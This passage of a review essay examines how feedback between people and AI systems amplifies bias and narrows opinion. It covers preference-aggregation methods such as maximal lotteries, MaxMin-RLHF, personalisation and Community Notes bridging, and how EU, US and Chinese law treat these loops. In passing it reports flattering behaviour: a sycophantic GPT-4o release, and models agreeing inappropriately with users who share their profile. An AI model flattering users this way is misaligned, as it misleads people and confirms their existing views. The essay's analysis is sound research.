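*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest human evidence, from a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

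The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. They then recruited 50 new people, whose answers showed no overall bias at first. These people judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. In the last block of trials, they answered "more sad" 61% of the time before seeing the network's answer, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

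When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time. The next group, who saw those people's answers, ended up close to its original rate of 50%.

In another case of majority amplification, the network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was also three percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Nothing in the faces predicted the random answers, so always choosing the more common one was the best strategy.

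It also mattered whether people believed they were dealing with an AI. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from another person, the final figure was 55% instead of 61%. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases when they knew that an AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% when they knew that a human did. In terms of the lock-in theory, people may trust a chatbot considerably more than they trust each other.

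In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots on a screen went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised people's own estimates by about two points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people to a similar degree, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. The same process can therefore improve people's judgement, though they may not notice when it makes their judgement worse.

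The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and the share choosing the white man rose from 32% to 38% after they saw these images. It did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

None of these experiments ran the loop more than once. The network learned from the first group and influenced the second, but it was not then trained on the second group's judgements. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effects last. The tasks with faces and dots had correct answers, and a bias in such judgements is much easier to acquire, and perhaps to lose, than a moral conviction.

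### Models that learn from models

Beliefs can also spread between AI systems without users adopting them, because developers train on web pages that other companies' models have written. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites research that found up to 40% of content on sites such as Quora was AI-generated.

They trained one small Llama model on science questions and another on school maths, and gave both the same collection of books. They then retrained both models for 15 generations on varying mixtures of the original data and text generated by the two models. The table shows the results for maths. A lower loss means better predictions, and a similarity of 1 means the two models' answers have the same meaning.

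| Data used for retraining | Science model's loss on maths (initially 2.0) | Maths model's loss on maths (initially 1.2) | Similarity of their answers (initially 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| Half original, half generated | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.93 |
| Generated only | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.94 |

With the even mixture, the science model learned a good deal of maths from the other model's text, and the maths model lost almost nothing. Their answers also became more alike, which is partly a good sign in maths, since two models that solve a problem correctly should agree. On passages from the books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the mixture and to 0.59 with the original data alone, so most of that increase didn't require the models to learn from each other.

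The last row of the table shows a mild form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated text get worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a dialect word, and a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If a developer samples 1,000 documents from the model, there is a 37% chance that none contains the word. A new model trained only on a sample without the word will never see it, and neither will its successors.

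Developers rarely discard all their human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the original data instead of replacing it. Vu and colleagues report a theoretical result that the error then stays within a fixed limit, a factor of π²/6, or about 1.64. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist even with mixed data, and suggests that developers may have to add fresh human data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that studies have found this prevents collapse.

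Small groups can suffer serious losses even when the average error is bounded. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the main threat is narrowness rather than gibberish, especially for communities with little text online. It warns that filters for generated text may also remove authentic writing that looks unusual.

Fresh human data is a weaker remedy for lock-in than for model collapse. A person can write every word of an essay and still repeat an opinion that came from a chatbot. As *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out, models may have shaped people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Breaking lock-in requires evidence that people gathered independently of the model, such as the notes the gardener took before she first asked it for advice.

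### What could break the loop

Qiu and colleagues name two forces that work against lock-in: fact-checking, and model abilities that do not come from users. Their theory already includes a third, since every user observes something new at each step. Above the threshold, those observations are too weak to overcome the inflated confidence.

Fresh observations could help by reducing trust, an effect the theory leaves out. If the cherry tree flowers in March for three years running, the gardener may stop believing the chatbot. The theorem holds only if trust stays above the threshold for ever. If the product instead fell to 0.9, borrowed confidence would shrink by 10% with each round trip, and the users' own observations would eventually bring them back to the truth. Confidence that had grown a million-fold would take about 130 round trips to shrink back. If each round trip needed a new version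 of the chatbot, and versions came out every three months, that would take more than 30 years.

Fact-checking also lowers trust in particular claims if the checkers use independent sources. A checker who consults the same chatbot, or articles written with its help, adds another round of double counting.

Abilities that a model does not learn from users reduce the other factor in the product, the chatbot's reliance on what users believe. A developer can reward a model for code that passes tests or for correct maths solutions, and agreement among users cannot make a failing program pass. There is no equivalent test for questions such as assisted dying, where a model has little to learn from except what people have said and chosen. The loop therefore has the fewest checks on questions where a locked-in belief would be hardest to recognise as wrong.

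## Can feedback be combined in ways that preserve disagreement?

Developers can stop one view from taking over a shared model, but each method requires them to choose what should happen when people disagree. The evidence for several of these methods comes mainly from proofs or simulated raters. The best public record of one in use comes from Community Notes, the system that X's users run to add context to misleading posts.

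In the car ban example, 55 of 100 people preferred a full ban, then a weekend ban, then no ban. The other 45 preferred a weekend ban, then no ban, then a full ban. Ordinary training, with its Borda ranking and later sharpening, led the chatbot to recommend the weekend ban 99.5% of the time. Each remedy below would give these people something different.

### Matching outputs to opinions

One answer to disagreement is to express each view about as often as people hold it. In ordinary training, the penalty for moving away from the reference model does two jobs at once: it favours outputs that the reference model would also give, and it keeps outputs varied. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each job its own weight. Training maximises

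average reward + v × variety − b × unlikeliness under the reference model.

Variety here is the entropy of the model's outputs, which is highest when all answers are equally common. Unlikeliness is the average of −ln(reference probability). Ordinary training is the special case in which v equals b. With two answers, training ends at

new odds = reference odds^(b/v) × people's odds^(1/v).

The table shows how often a fully trained model would give the more popular answer if the reference model gave both equally often.

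| Weight on variety, v | Output share with 60% support | Output share with 80% support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training at b = 0.1) | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

At v = 1 the outputs match the population, and the reference model has little effect on them. At b = 0.1, an answer with 80% support makes up 83% of outputs if the reference model gives it nine times as often as the other answer, and 76% if the reference model gives it a ninth as often.

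These results are proofs that assume training fully succeeds. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a middle setting worked best, but some of the clearest gains came at settings very close to ordinary training. On hard school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, a model trained at v = 0.11 solved 58%, compared with 49% for ordinary training. But on easy problems, its first attempt was right only 24% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary training. At v = 0.11, a view with 80% support would still make up more than 99.999% of outputs, so the maths results provide almost no evidence about fair representation.

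At v = 0.2, the model's stories and its positions on 60 political statements became more varied. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. This soon produced strings of non-words, whereas the output of Soft Preference Learning remained mostly readable even at high settings, though its quality fell. All the experiments used versions of one small model, Mistral-7B, and none checked whether the mix of views matched a real population's.

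With three or more answers, the guarantee of proportionality holds only if Bradley-Terry scores fit people's preferences exactly, which they don't in the car example. At v = 1, with a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the chatbot would recommend a full ban 33% of the time, a weekend ban 55% and no ban 12%, even though nobody ranks no ban first and everyone prefers a weekend ban to it.

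A model's outputs can also be proportional only to the opinions of the people who gave feedback. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) report that about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data in the project behind HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that Slocum and colleagues used. A perfectly proportional model trained on HH-RLHF would mostly reproduce the balance of opinion among those workers.

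Even with a representative panel, a user who asks once sees one view, with no sign that others exist. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. The chatbot can then show, side by side, the answers each reward model scores highest. The user can see the disagreement within a single conversation, but the answer takes longer to read and someone still has to decide how many views to include.

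### Drawing lots when majorities contradict each other

Majorities can form a circle even if every person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose 100 people rank three answers as follows:

- 40 people rank them A, B, C
- 35 people rank them B, C, A
- 25 people rank them C, A, B

People prefer answer A to B by 65 to 35, B to C by 75 to 25, and C to A by 60 to 40. Whichever answer a developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. Ordinary reward training scores all three on a single scale, so its ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. It ranks B first because B has the highest average win rate, even though 65 people prefer A to B.

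A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other answer or mix of answers would beat the lottery on average. Here the probabilities are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Compare this lottery with a chatbot that always gives A. Half the time, the lottery also gives A and the two tie. In 20% of cases it gives B, which loses to A by 30 points, and in 30% it gives C, which beats A by 20 points. Averaged over all cases, the loss and the gain are 6 points each, so they cancel out. The lottery also ties on average with a chatbot that always gives B and with one that always gives C.

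The probabilities don't match people's first choices. B is the favourite of 35 people but gets 20%, because the probabilities depend on the margin of each majority.

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list, so Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to whole models. The developer trains a system to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot against opponents built from its earlier versions, using the system's predictions to decide which answer wins. The aim is a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time.

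The main evidence for this method is mathematical. Gölz and colleagues showed that it achieves the best possible guarantee against lost benefit when each person makes one comparison. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee still holds when the developer penalises movement away from the reference model, provided the method is compared with other models that stay as close to that reference. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery's balance between views, although near-copies can. Slocum and colleagues object that such methods require complex training with several interacting models.

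The maximal lottery does not help a minority when one answer beats every other. In the car example, the full ban beats both alternatives by 55 to 45. Any lottery that sometimes gave another answer would lose, on average, to a chatbot that always recommended the full ban. The maximal lottery therefore recommends the ban every time, although 45 people like it least, and it would do the same with a majority of 51. It amplifies the majority even more than the sharpening formula does, unless a penalty keeps the chatbot near a more varied reference model.

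### Protecting the group that does worst

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, prioritises the group of raters that the chatbot serves worst. The developer divides raters into groups whose members have similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. The chatbot then learns to raise the lowest of the groups' average scores.

Suppose the 55 people in the car example get a benefit of 1 from hearing the case for a full ban, 0.5 from the case for a weekend ban and 0 from the case for no ban. The other 45 get 1 from a weekend ban, 0.5 from no ban and 0 from a full ban. If the chatbot always recommends a weekend ban, the 55 average 0.5 and the 45 average 1. If it recommends a full ban a third of the time and a weekend ban otherwise, both groups average 0.67, and no other mix gives the worse-off group a higher average.

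The average over all 100 people falls only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.67. But the rule ignores group size. If 99 people wanted a full ban and one wanted a weekend ban, the chatbot would use the same mix, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.67. How the developer divides people into groups can therefore matter more than how many people hold each view.

Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry scores do not provide. Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 1 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. The developer has to decide what counts as zero benefit for each group, because this cannot be determined from the pairwise comparisons.

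*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested separate reward models with 60 simulated raters, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. From 971 comparisons, a single reward model predicted 46.9% of the raters' choices correctly, while separate models for three automatically detected groups predicted 67.9%. Using separate models also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

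These figures only weakly support the claim that averaging lets a majority dominate. The single reward model predicted fewer than half the picks correctly, which is worse than chance and suggests that it had other problems. The paper labels one group the majority, but the simulation gave every group the same number of raters. The software only partly recovered the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a language model on the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot's answers would change.

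A rule that protects the worst-off also requires information about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The average benefit is the same, but an egalitarian developer would choose the first answer. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split in their choices could mean that nobody cares or that two camps care intensely.

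Asking each person to make two comparisons can distinguish these cases under some assumptions. For example, indifferent people asked about two similar pairs would give matching answers about half the time, whereas people with firm convictions would nearly always do so. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Longer rating scales can also capture this information. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, give the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each have 60% approval. A yes-or-no vote makes them look alike, while a longer scale could show people clustered at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic.

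In one study, 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, and two methods used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict the distribution of the other 19's answers. The simpler one adjusted the average pattern of answers towards a prior guess. The more sophisticated one learned from past questions how individual answers related to the overall distribution. With five-point ratings, it needed about 44% fewer people to predict equally well, but with yes-or-no answers it hardly helped. Aggregating feedback well therefore depends partly on asking better questions, though one small panel can't show how large the saving would be elsewhere.

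### Giving each person a different answer

A personalised chatbot could recommend a full ban to the 55 people and a weekend ban to the 45, giving everyone the answer they prefer. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should aim for this. On this view, averaged feedback describes a typical user who may not exist.

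Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as tone, length and technical detail. A model that follows the majority on each matches all three preferences of only 22% of people.

Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than non-personalised ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. Personalisation is also less expensive than it seems, because a developer can store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and one system can serve thousands of these sets from a single chip. But benchmarks like LaMP measure how well a model fits a person's existing preferences, and can't show whether that fit is good for her.

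In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) worry mainly that a model that adapts to one person's feedback can narrow what she sees and confirm her opinions. If this happens to many people, society may become more polarised. Tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues give some support to the concern about confirmation, since models agreed inappropriately more often when given a matching user profile. The prediction about polarisation relies mostly on analogies with social media, where the evidence is mixed.

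Gârbacea accepts these risks and adds that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may make them less likely to reconsider those preferences. But a shared model narrows opinion too. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. A fair comparison therefore weighs the influence of personalised models against that of shared ones. Still, the claim that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without disadvantaging anyone else is too strong, because everyone has to reveal more about themselves. A system can infer political views or health problems from seemingly harmless style preferences.

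Personalised chatbots, like personalised recommendations, still depend on pooled feedback. Few users give enough feedback to train a model from scratch, so most methods describe each person as a mix of a few common patterns, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Someone who fits none of the patterns gets an approximation based on other people. Kirk and colleagues warn that people whose needs differ most from the default may have to do the most work to correct it.

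Gârbacea proposes limiting how far a chatbot adapts to each user, depending on the subject. Users could freely adjust style, length and level of expertise, while facts and safety rules would be the same for everyone. On questions of value, which fall between these categories, a chatbot could adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users inspect and delete what it has learned about them and ensuring that they still meet opposing views. The hardest cases remain unresolved. If a chatbot always adds the other side's best argument on assisted dying, it protects against a narrowing of users' views, but some users will regard that as the imposition they wanted to avoid.

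Kirk and colleagues focus on who sets the limits. In their proposal, the law rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Companies then add their own restrictions, and users can adjust what remains. One company might let its chatbot adopt far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist ones. Someone still has to set these limits for many people at once, whether by law, company policy or public deliberation, so people who disagree about values will also disagree about the limits.

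Some disagreements also require a shared decision. Two people can have chatbots with different senses of humour, but their city can have only one traffic policy. If each resident hears only the case for the policy they already favour, the city may find it harder to choose one.

### Rewarding approval across the usual divide

Bridging ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree, not by total approval. On Community Notes, contributors write short notes about posts and rate other people's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the model behind the ranking:

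predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Raters don't state their politics, but those who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar positions. If a rater and a note have positions on the same side of zero, the last term raises the predicted rating. Approval that comes from shared sympathies therefore counts towards the note's position, and only the remaining approval counts towards its helpfulness. X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.4.

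Suppose 80% of raters are in a camp at position +1 and 20% in a camp at −1. The overall average is 0.25 and everyone is equally generous. The first camp gives note P an average rating of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.1. Both camps give note Q 0.7. P has the higher overall average, 0.74 against 0.70. But its scores fit a helpfulness of 0.25 and a position of 0.4, so X would hide it. Q has a helpfulness of 0.45 and a position of 0, so X would show it. (The real software also penalises large values, which this example leaves out.)

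In the car example, such a rule would probably favour the weekend ban, if the 55 people found it acceptable. Unlike the Borda rule, it requires knowing which people usually disagree. X's software places each person on a single line, so it may miss a group that differs from everyone else in some other way. An accurate note may never appear if one camp dislikes it. Waiting for approval from both sides also takes time, and notes are much less effective when they come late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours.

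In September 2022 Twitter (now X) began scoring contributors by whether their ratings matched each note's final status. New contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Writers lost that right if three of their last five notes received the final status "not helpful". The score was meant to reward a record of accuracy, but it measured agreement with the outcome.

Alimohammadi and colleagues used the public records to compare behaviour before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their position fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

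The share of posts whose first note reached "helpful" status also rose less on controversial topics, from 6.1% to 12.6%, than on uncontroversial ones, from 6.2% to 19.9%. Twitter had loosened its definition of "helpful" around that time, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the rise. The share of ratings that went to controversial notes was 7.5 percentage points lower among raters in the minority than among other raters.

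This pattern fits people hiding their disagreement to protect their standing, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. Twitter made notes visible to all US users in October 2022, and Elon Musk took over the company at the end of that month. New contributors and new subjects arrived at the same time. The correlation fell among the same 1,202 people, so a change of membership can't explain it, but they may have been rating different kinds of notes.

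The researchers also show mathematically how such behaviour would affect the ranking. They assume that each person reports a compromise between their private opinion and the consensus they expect, leaning further towards the consensus on controversial notes. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8 and weighs both equally reports 0.5. If people behave this way, the software misestimates the helpfulness of at least one note, however many ratings it collects. It also places moderate members of the minority on the majority's side, so the minority appears to shrink even though nobody's private opinion has changed.

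Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by how often they agree with the outcome. The software first fits the model as before and measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each person by 1 divided by their average squared error. A rater who is typically off by 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one who is off by 0.3. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence, because the model already takes their position into account.

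On records from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%, so typical predictions improved much more than the worst ones. The researchers prove that these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness in the long run, but only if people report their honest opinions. They leave open whether the new rule would make people more honest.

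It could also favour partisans. Someone who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is highly predictable and would get a large weight, while someone who judges each note on its merits may be harder to predict and would count for less. Better predictions of ratings don't mean that the chosen notes are more accurate. Only a live trial would show how contributors adapt.

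### Learning about what people haven't seen

A recommender also gets no evidence of disagreement about items it never shows, and its records mix people's tastes with the influence of its own recommendations. One way to correct the records is to give more weight to choices that the system made unlikely.

Suppose 1,000 people are shown a list of films. All of them look at the first film and 400 click on it, while only 160 look at the tenth and 100 click on it. Dividing each film's clicks by the number of people who looked at it gives 40% for the first and 63% for the tenth, so the tenth ranks higher even though the first got four times as many clicks.

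The developer has to know the 16% to make this correction. They can find it by shuffling a small random share of lists, because a film's place in those lists no longer depends on its appeal. The correction can't help films that the system never shows, and it becomes unreliable for films that hardly anyone sees. If people have one chance in a thousand of noticing a film, each click on it counts a thousand times, and a few accidental clicks can push it to the top.

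The system therefore also has to explore, by deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. If people click on 30% of ordinary recommendations but only 5% of random ones, giving one place in 20 to a random item lowers the overall rate to 28.75%. Today's users get worse recommendations as a result, while most of the benefit goes to future users and people with unusual tastes. Each trial can be more informative if the system chooses items it has little data on instead of picking completely at random.

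Chatbot developers can explore too, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did successfully when they asked a model for answers that reflected different values.

There is less evidence that these corrections reduce homogenisation in recommenders. One preliminary test of reweighting, by Chaney and colleagues, was promising, but its simulated users had fixed tastes, so there was always a true preference to recover. If years of recommendations have changed a real person's tastes, reweighting her clicks can recover only her present tastes, including those changes.

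## What does the law require of systems that learn from their users?

Most laws on data and online services protect individuals or forbid particular content, but pooled feedback can cause changes that neither kind of law covers. Suppose a video service has 60 million users in the European Union. Every user has accepted its terms, sees nothing illegal and finds the videos varied enough. But the service keeps retraining on clicks that its own recommendations influenced, and this reduces the variety of political views seen across the whole population by 5% a year, or 40% over ten years. Nobody planned this change, and no user could discover it from their own screen.

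### Europe's rules for large platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places several duties on companies that run recommender systems. Article 27 requires nearly all online platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, which criteria matter most in deciding what people see and how users can change them. The service in the example could truthfully write that it recommends videos like those a user has watched and those that similar users enjoyed. Users who read this would learn how the feed works, but not that everyone's feeds, taken together, are becoming less varied.

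Stricter duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large. Article 38 requires these services to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict, for example, someone's interests. The company decides what that feed shows. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. This could increase homogenisation, since Spotify's listeners were more alike with a popularity list than with personalised recommendations. The option may also come too late, because switching off the algorithm in the experiment on X had no detectable effect on people's political opinions.

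Articles 34 and 35 come closest to covering the example. At least once a year, a very large service must assess the systemic risks it creates, including harm to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. The assessment must consider how the company designed its recommender (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender. A steady loss of political variety could count as harm to civic discourse, but the Act does not set a measure of variety or limit how far it may fall. The company also writes the assessment itself, although outside auditors review it. It could therefore attribute a 5% fall in variety to a quiet year for news and give the same explanation the next year.

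Article 40 lets outsiders look for what the company missed. *Regulating high-reach AI* points out that platforms' terms of service had long hampered independent research. Approved researchers can now request data to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect in October 2025. The law firm Freshfields notes that regulators can also demand that a company explain its recommender's design, logic and testing. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A researcher with several years of records of what a large sample of people saw could detect the narrowing, but only if someone suspected it first and the company had kept the records.

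In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night. The Commission thought TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can inspect the evidence and reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

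These findings treat the system that selects the videos as a source of harm, even if each video is harmless on its own. But compulsive use is visible in one person's records, while detecting a loss of collective diversity requires comparing many people's feeds. The Commission opened another investigation of TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election was annulled. It concerns the risk that outsiders manipulate the recommender, so it is not aimed at a slow, unplanned loss of diversity either.

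### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's later input, and must deal with any loops that remain. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against applicants from one group. Fewer of them get jobs, and if the developer retrains the system on those decisions, the bias grows.

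The article is mainly about accuracy and reliability, which can suffer when a feedback loop makes new data unlike the data a model learned from, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The wording suits hiring, where an auditor can compare how the system treats different groups. It suits the video service less well, because a feed can lose variety without treating any group of users worse than another. The Act doesn't define "bias", so a lawyer could argue that losing minority views is a form of it.

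Developers of high-risk systems must also show that they meet the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Applied strictly, this would be unworkable for a system that changes every day, so Article 43(4) exempts changes that the developer planned at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the developer carries out the assessment without an outside body, so the same company can decide which changes to allow and check that they are acceptable.

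As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it along with the other main requirements for high-risk systems. The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, which is in another part of the same chapter, but an assessment under it has little to check until the requirements apply.

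The amended law also exempts systems already on the market on those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that releases a learning system in November 2027 could argue that the system remains exempt because years of further learning have changed its behaviour but not its design.

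Most chatbots and feeds will remain outside these rules even then, because they are not legally high-risk. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and AI intended for a list of uses. The listed use closest to the example is influencing elections or people's votes, which applies only if the developer intends the system for that purpose. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives as examples targeted political advertising, chatbots that promote a candidate and apps that advise people how to vote.

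The Commission's draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems that include political content among other things, although the Commission accepts that these systems can influence political opinions. They also exclude general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy, interprets the draft as covering chatbots that lack such safeguards, but asks the Commission to say so more clearly. The Partnership expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

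The example falls outside the rule because the rule applies only to systems designed to influence voters. Value drift is unintended by definition, and homogenisation usually is too, so the rule will rarely cover either.

The Act has also banned manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only where there is significant harm, which would be hard to show when each user sees a slightly narrower range of videos. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, including harm to society as a whole. A chatbot that narrowed public opinion could in principle count as such a risk, but these duties include no specific rule on feedback loops.

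### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets developers plan changes in advance, but it reviews the plans itself. Under a 2022 amendment to US law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a medical device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

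For example, a company that makes software to detect bleeding in brain scans might retrain it every three months, adding scans from new hospitals. Its plan could require every version to detect at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans that the company never uses for training. If a version fails, the company keeps the old one.

The fixed standard matters because a test that compares each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose a video service releases a new recommender every week and allows each one to offer up to 1% less variety than the last. After 50 versions, the feed could have lost about 40% of its variety, even though every version passed the test. A limit measured against the first version would stop the decline much earlier, so a plan of this kind could catch the narrowing, provided the company had a suitable measure of variety.

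The FDA has no power over an ordinary video feed, however. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because experts can check whether a scan shows a bleed but can't determine the correct variety of political views. A plan also protects only against problems its writers thought to measure. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed under a change plan built on OpenAI's release tests.

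### China's user controls and official values

China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Four government bodies issued its rules on algorithmic recommendations, which took effect in March 2022. Under Article 17, a company must let people turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or turn off algorithmic recommendations altogether. It must also let them choose or delete the tags it uses to describe them, such as "football fan", whereas the Digital Services Act doesn't require an editable list of tags.

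The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that supports the social order. Under Article 11, they must prominently display content that fits mainstream values, including on the first screen of the home page, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also register details of their algorithms with the government.

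The duty to promote favoured content can itself cause homogenisation. Suppose a feed has ten places, and the service fills the first three with the same approved videos for everyone. If all the videos are equally appealing, and attention falls with position at the rate Chaney and colleagues assumed in their simulation, those three receive 56% of the attention. More than half of what people watch is then the same, even if the other seven videos are perfectly matched to each person.

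Retraining can then extend the effect to the remaining seven places, because a recommender that doesn't correct for position starts to fill them with similar videos. The clicks eventually make an official choice look like public taste. Turning off personalisation doesn't help, because the duty also covers the general feed, and a feed without personal data tends to show everyone much the same things.

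In November 2024 the Chinese authorities began a campaign against "information cocoons". They told companies to recommend more varied content and forbade them to hook users with a stream of nearly identical items. This protects the variety of what each user sees, but a service could comply by giving every user the same broad mixture, which would reduce variety across users.

In the video service example, Chinese regulators would have the power to order a change. Whether they wanted one would depend on the direction of the drift. If people's views were converging on the officially favoured ones, the recommender would be doing what the rules require.

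### Consent, and who remains in the pool

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires a company to have a legal basis for training a model on people's conversations or posts. The company can ask for consent, or rely on a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh, in which case users can object. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities accepted that a legitimate interest can justify training AI, subject to conditions. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, partly because users could opt out.

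The United States has no general federal law that requires consent for training on user interactions, so companies largely set their own terms, as GitHub did with its opt-out for Copilot users.

These choices protect a person's privacy, but they also change whose views the developer pools. Suppose 55 of 100 users prefer answer A to a question and 45 prefer answer B. Supporters of A worry more about privacy, so 30% of them opt out, compared with 10% of B's supporters. The pool then contains 38.5 supporters of A for every 40.5 supporters of B, so B has the majority in the pool even though most users prefer A.

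Training can magnify this small reversal. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, a fully trained chatbot would have given answer A 88% of the time if nobody had opted out. With the opt-outs, it gives A only 38% of the time, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who opted out still use the chatbot, so their choice changes the answers everyone receives, including their own.

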